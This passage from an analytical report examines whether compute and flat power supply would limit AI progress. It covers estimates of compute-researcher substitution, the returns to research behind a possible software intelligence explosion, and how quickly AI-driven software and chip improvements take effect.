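Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If compute can easily replace researchers, the companies should have shifted heavily towards it. The elasticity of substitution measures this shift as the percentage rise in compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage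 of either holds research back however much there is of the other.

The result depended on how Whitfill and Wu counted compute. Using total operations, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which would make it easy for researchers to replace compute. When they instead counted how many experiments each company could run at the size of its largest models, the elasticity fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make compute irreplaceable. The largest models had grown so quickly that a full-sized experiment became more expensive, even though a single operation became cheaper every year.

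Neither estimate is strong. Both use the same 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the second result. The ratio also looks wrong for OpenAI, since Epoch AI has estimated that final training runs took only 10% of the company's research and development compute that year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity in the first result dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

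Small experiments could ease the shortage of compute if their results carry over to large models. A developer could run a thousand tests at a thousandth of full scale with the compute needed for one full-scale test. But small experiments can give misleading results, as short trials of 4-bit training did.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so each doubling of effort has come with about one doubling of efficiency. If that relationship holds, and research effort grows only as fast as chips improve with a flat power supply, at 30% a year, algorithmic progress would gradually slow to 30% a year as well. As a rough estimate, effective compute would then grow about 1.7-fold a year.

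That case allows for no growth in staff. If the number of researchers kept tripling each year and accounted for a third of research effort, roughly the share of salaries in the cost of developing a model, effort would grow by:

**3^(1/3) × 1.3^(2/3) ≈ 1.7 times a year**

Algorithms would then improve at close to the 1.57-fold rate in the scenario table, so over ten years the rows using that rate are more plausible than those assuming threefold progress. The exception would be if AI systems themselves add a great deal of research effort.

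### The case for acceleration from software alone

AI systems that do research could speed up their own improvement without more chips or power. If a model becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and those copies can look for further efficiency gains. Researchers call a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If the returns are r and AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes eight months, the tenth would take less than three months with returns of 1.2, but more than three years with returns of 0.8.

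Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance of acceleration at about 50%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with newer data and a more detailed model.

Tadepalli argues that both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of that work it can do with a given amount of compute must rise quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, developers have to spread the same chips across more tasks.

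Efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli estimates that it has grown 2.5-fold a year while laboratory staff grew 2.4-fold, which implies returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), compared with 3.45 for new tasks. Progress accelerated in 49% of 200,000 simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. It accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The simulations leave out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, which a flat power supply would cause.

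Such an acceleration could go a long way before reaching physical limits. Forethought estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold, as follows:

1. A person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP.
2. An AI as capable as the best humans might first need 10^29 FLOP of training, which is 5 orders of magnitude more.
3. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might save another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.
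4. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The second step is a guess about a future model whose training budget is 200 times Grok 4's. If Grok 4's budget were enough, the total would be about 7 to 13 orders of magnitude. The third step is even more speculative, because nobody has built a system that learns as efficiently as a person. But the scenarios above require far less than a trillionfold improvement in software. Ten years of threefold progress a year would use up less than 5 of the 12 orders of magnitude.

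Forethought estimates that better conventional chips would raise the total potential growth to 14 orders of magnitude, and that chips close to Landauer's bound would raise it to 18. Producing more chips could add 5 using energy captured on Earth, for a total of 23, and another 9 using all the sun's output, for a total of 32. Only the gains from producing more chips depend on a larger energy supply, so 18 of the 23 orders of magnitude theoretically possible on Earth would still be available with flat power. However, flat power could greatly affect how quickly developers achieve that growth.

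### Whether acceleration has begun

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how useful AI would have to be for progress to sustain its own acceleration. If returns to research are 1 and each e-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points, every extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. The benefit was close to zero in early 2025, and models have gained 16 ECI points since then, so the reported gain works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, and coding is only part of research. They also expect the figure to rise as models improve.

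AI help could still make up for some of the lost growth in compute even if progress never accelerates. A better model raises research effort, which produces better algorithms, which improve the model again by a smaller amount. Let L be 6.5 times the rise in research effort per ECI point. If better chips raise both training compute and other research inputs by 30% a year, the same model gives long-run growth of:

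**growth of algorithmic efficiency = 1.3^((1 + L) / (1 − L)) per year**

| Rise in research effort per ECI point | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| 4.5% | 1.6× | 2.1× |
| 9% | 2.7× | 3.5× |
| Above 15% | Accelerates | Accelerates |

AI assistance would nearly restore the threefold progress of recent years at 9% a point, but would add little at half that rate. The formula assumes that AI keeps adding to research at the same rate even when experiments are scarce, so the higher figures are optimistic if compute and researchers are complements.

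AI agents that do research also use power that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Growth like that is easier to accommodate while total compute is growing. With a flat power supply, every extra agent would take power from an experiment, a training run or a paying user.

### How soon AI could improve efficiency

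AI is already making chips in use more efficient. Whitfill and Wu report that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses language models to search for better algorithms, cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. At the recent rate of algorithmic progress, a gain of that size takes about three days. New serving software brought a far larger gain, of up to 2.7 times, on Nvidia's GB300 systems.

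AI agents tested in 2026 were more capable than earlier ones, but they quickly ran out of easy improvements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had agents look for ways to train NanoGPT, a small language model, faster. People who work on this problem estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. The agents' first improvements cost less than that, but they made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. In AI companies' own tests, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

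Some of these savings also have a fixed limit. EPRI puts typical utilisation in training at 30% to 40%, so even perfect low-level code could raise output to only 2.5 to 3.3 times its current level. Progress can stall earlier if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two steps each take half the computation in training, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The whole process then becomes only 1.98 times as efficient (1 / (0.5 + 0.005)). Any further gain has to come almost entirely from the other step.

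The main advantage of software is that it takes effect quickly:

| Improvement | Delay before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Low-level code and job scheduling | Almost none once tested |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Days to months |
| Training a new model | About 3 months |
| New chip technology | Many months to produce, then about 2 years for the average chip in use to catch up |
| New chip factories | Years |

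The delays for training, chips and factories are Forethought's estimates, except for the time the average chip takes to catch up. With flat power, operators could put new chips into existing buildings, avoiding the roughly two years that Epoch AI says a gigawatt-scale data centre takes to build. They might still have to replace the cooling and power equipment, because recent chips each draw much more power than older ones.

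AI-designed chips would do little for average efficiency in the first two or three years of a power shortage but could improve it a lot by the tenth. Forethought puts the chance that AI-driven chip research would accelerate by itself at about 65%, higher than for software, because performance per dollar has historically doubled about five times for each doubling of hardware research. Energy efficiency has improved more slowly than performance per dollar, so the returns to research are probably lower when the power supply is flat. New factories would help least, since operators could run the extra chips only by slowing down or switching off others.
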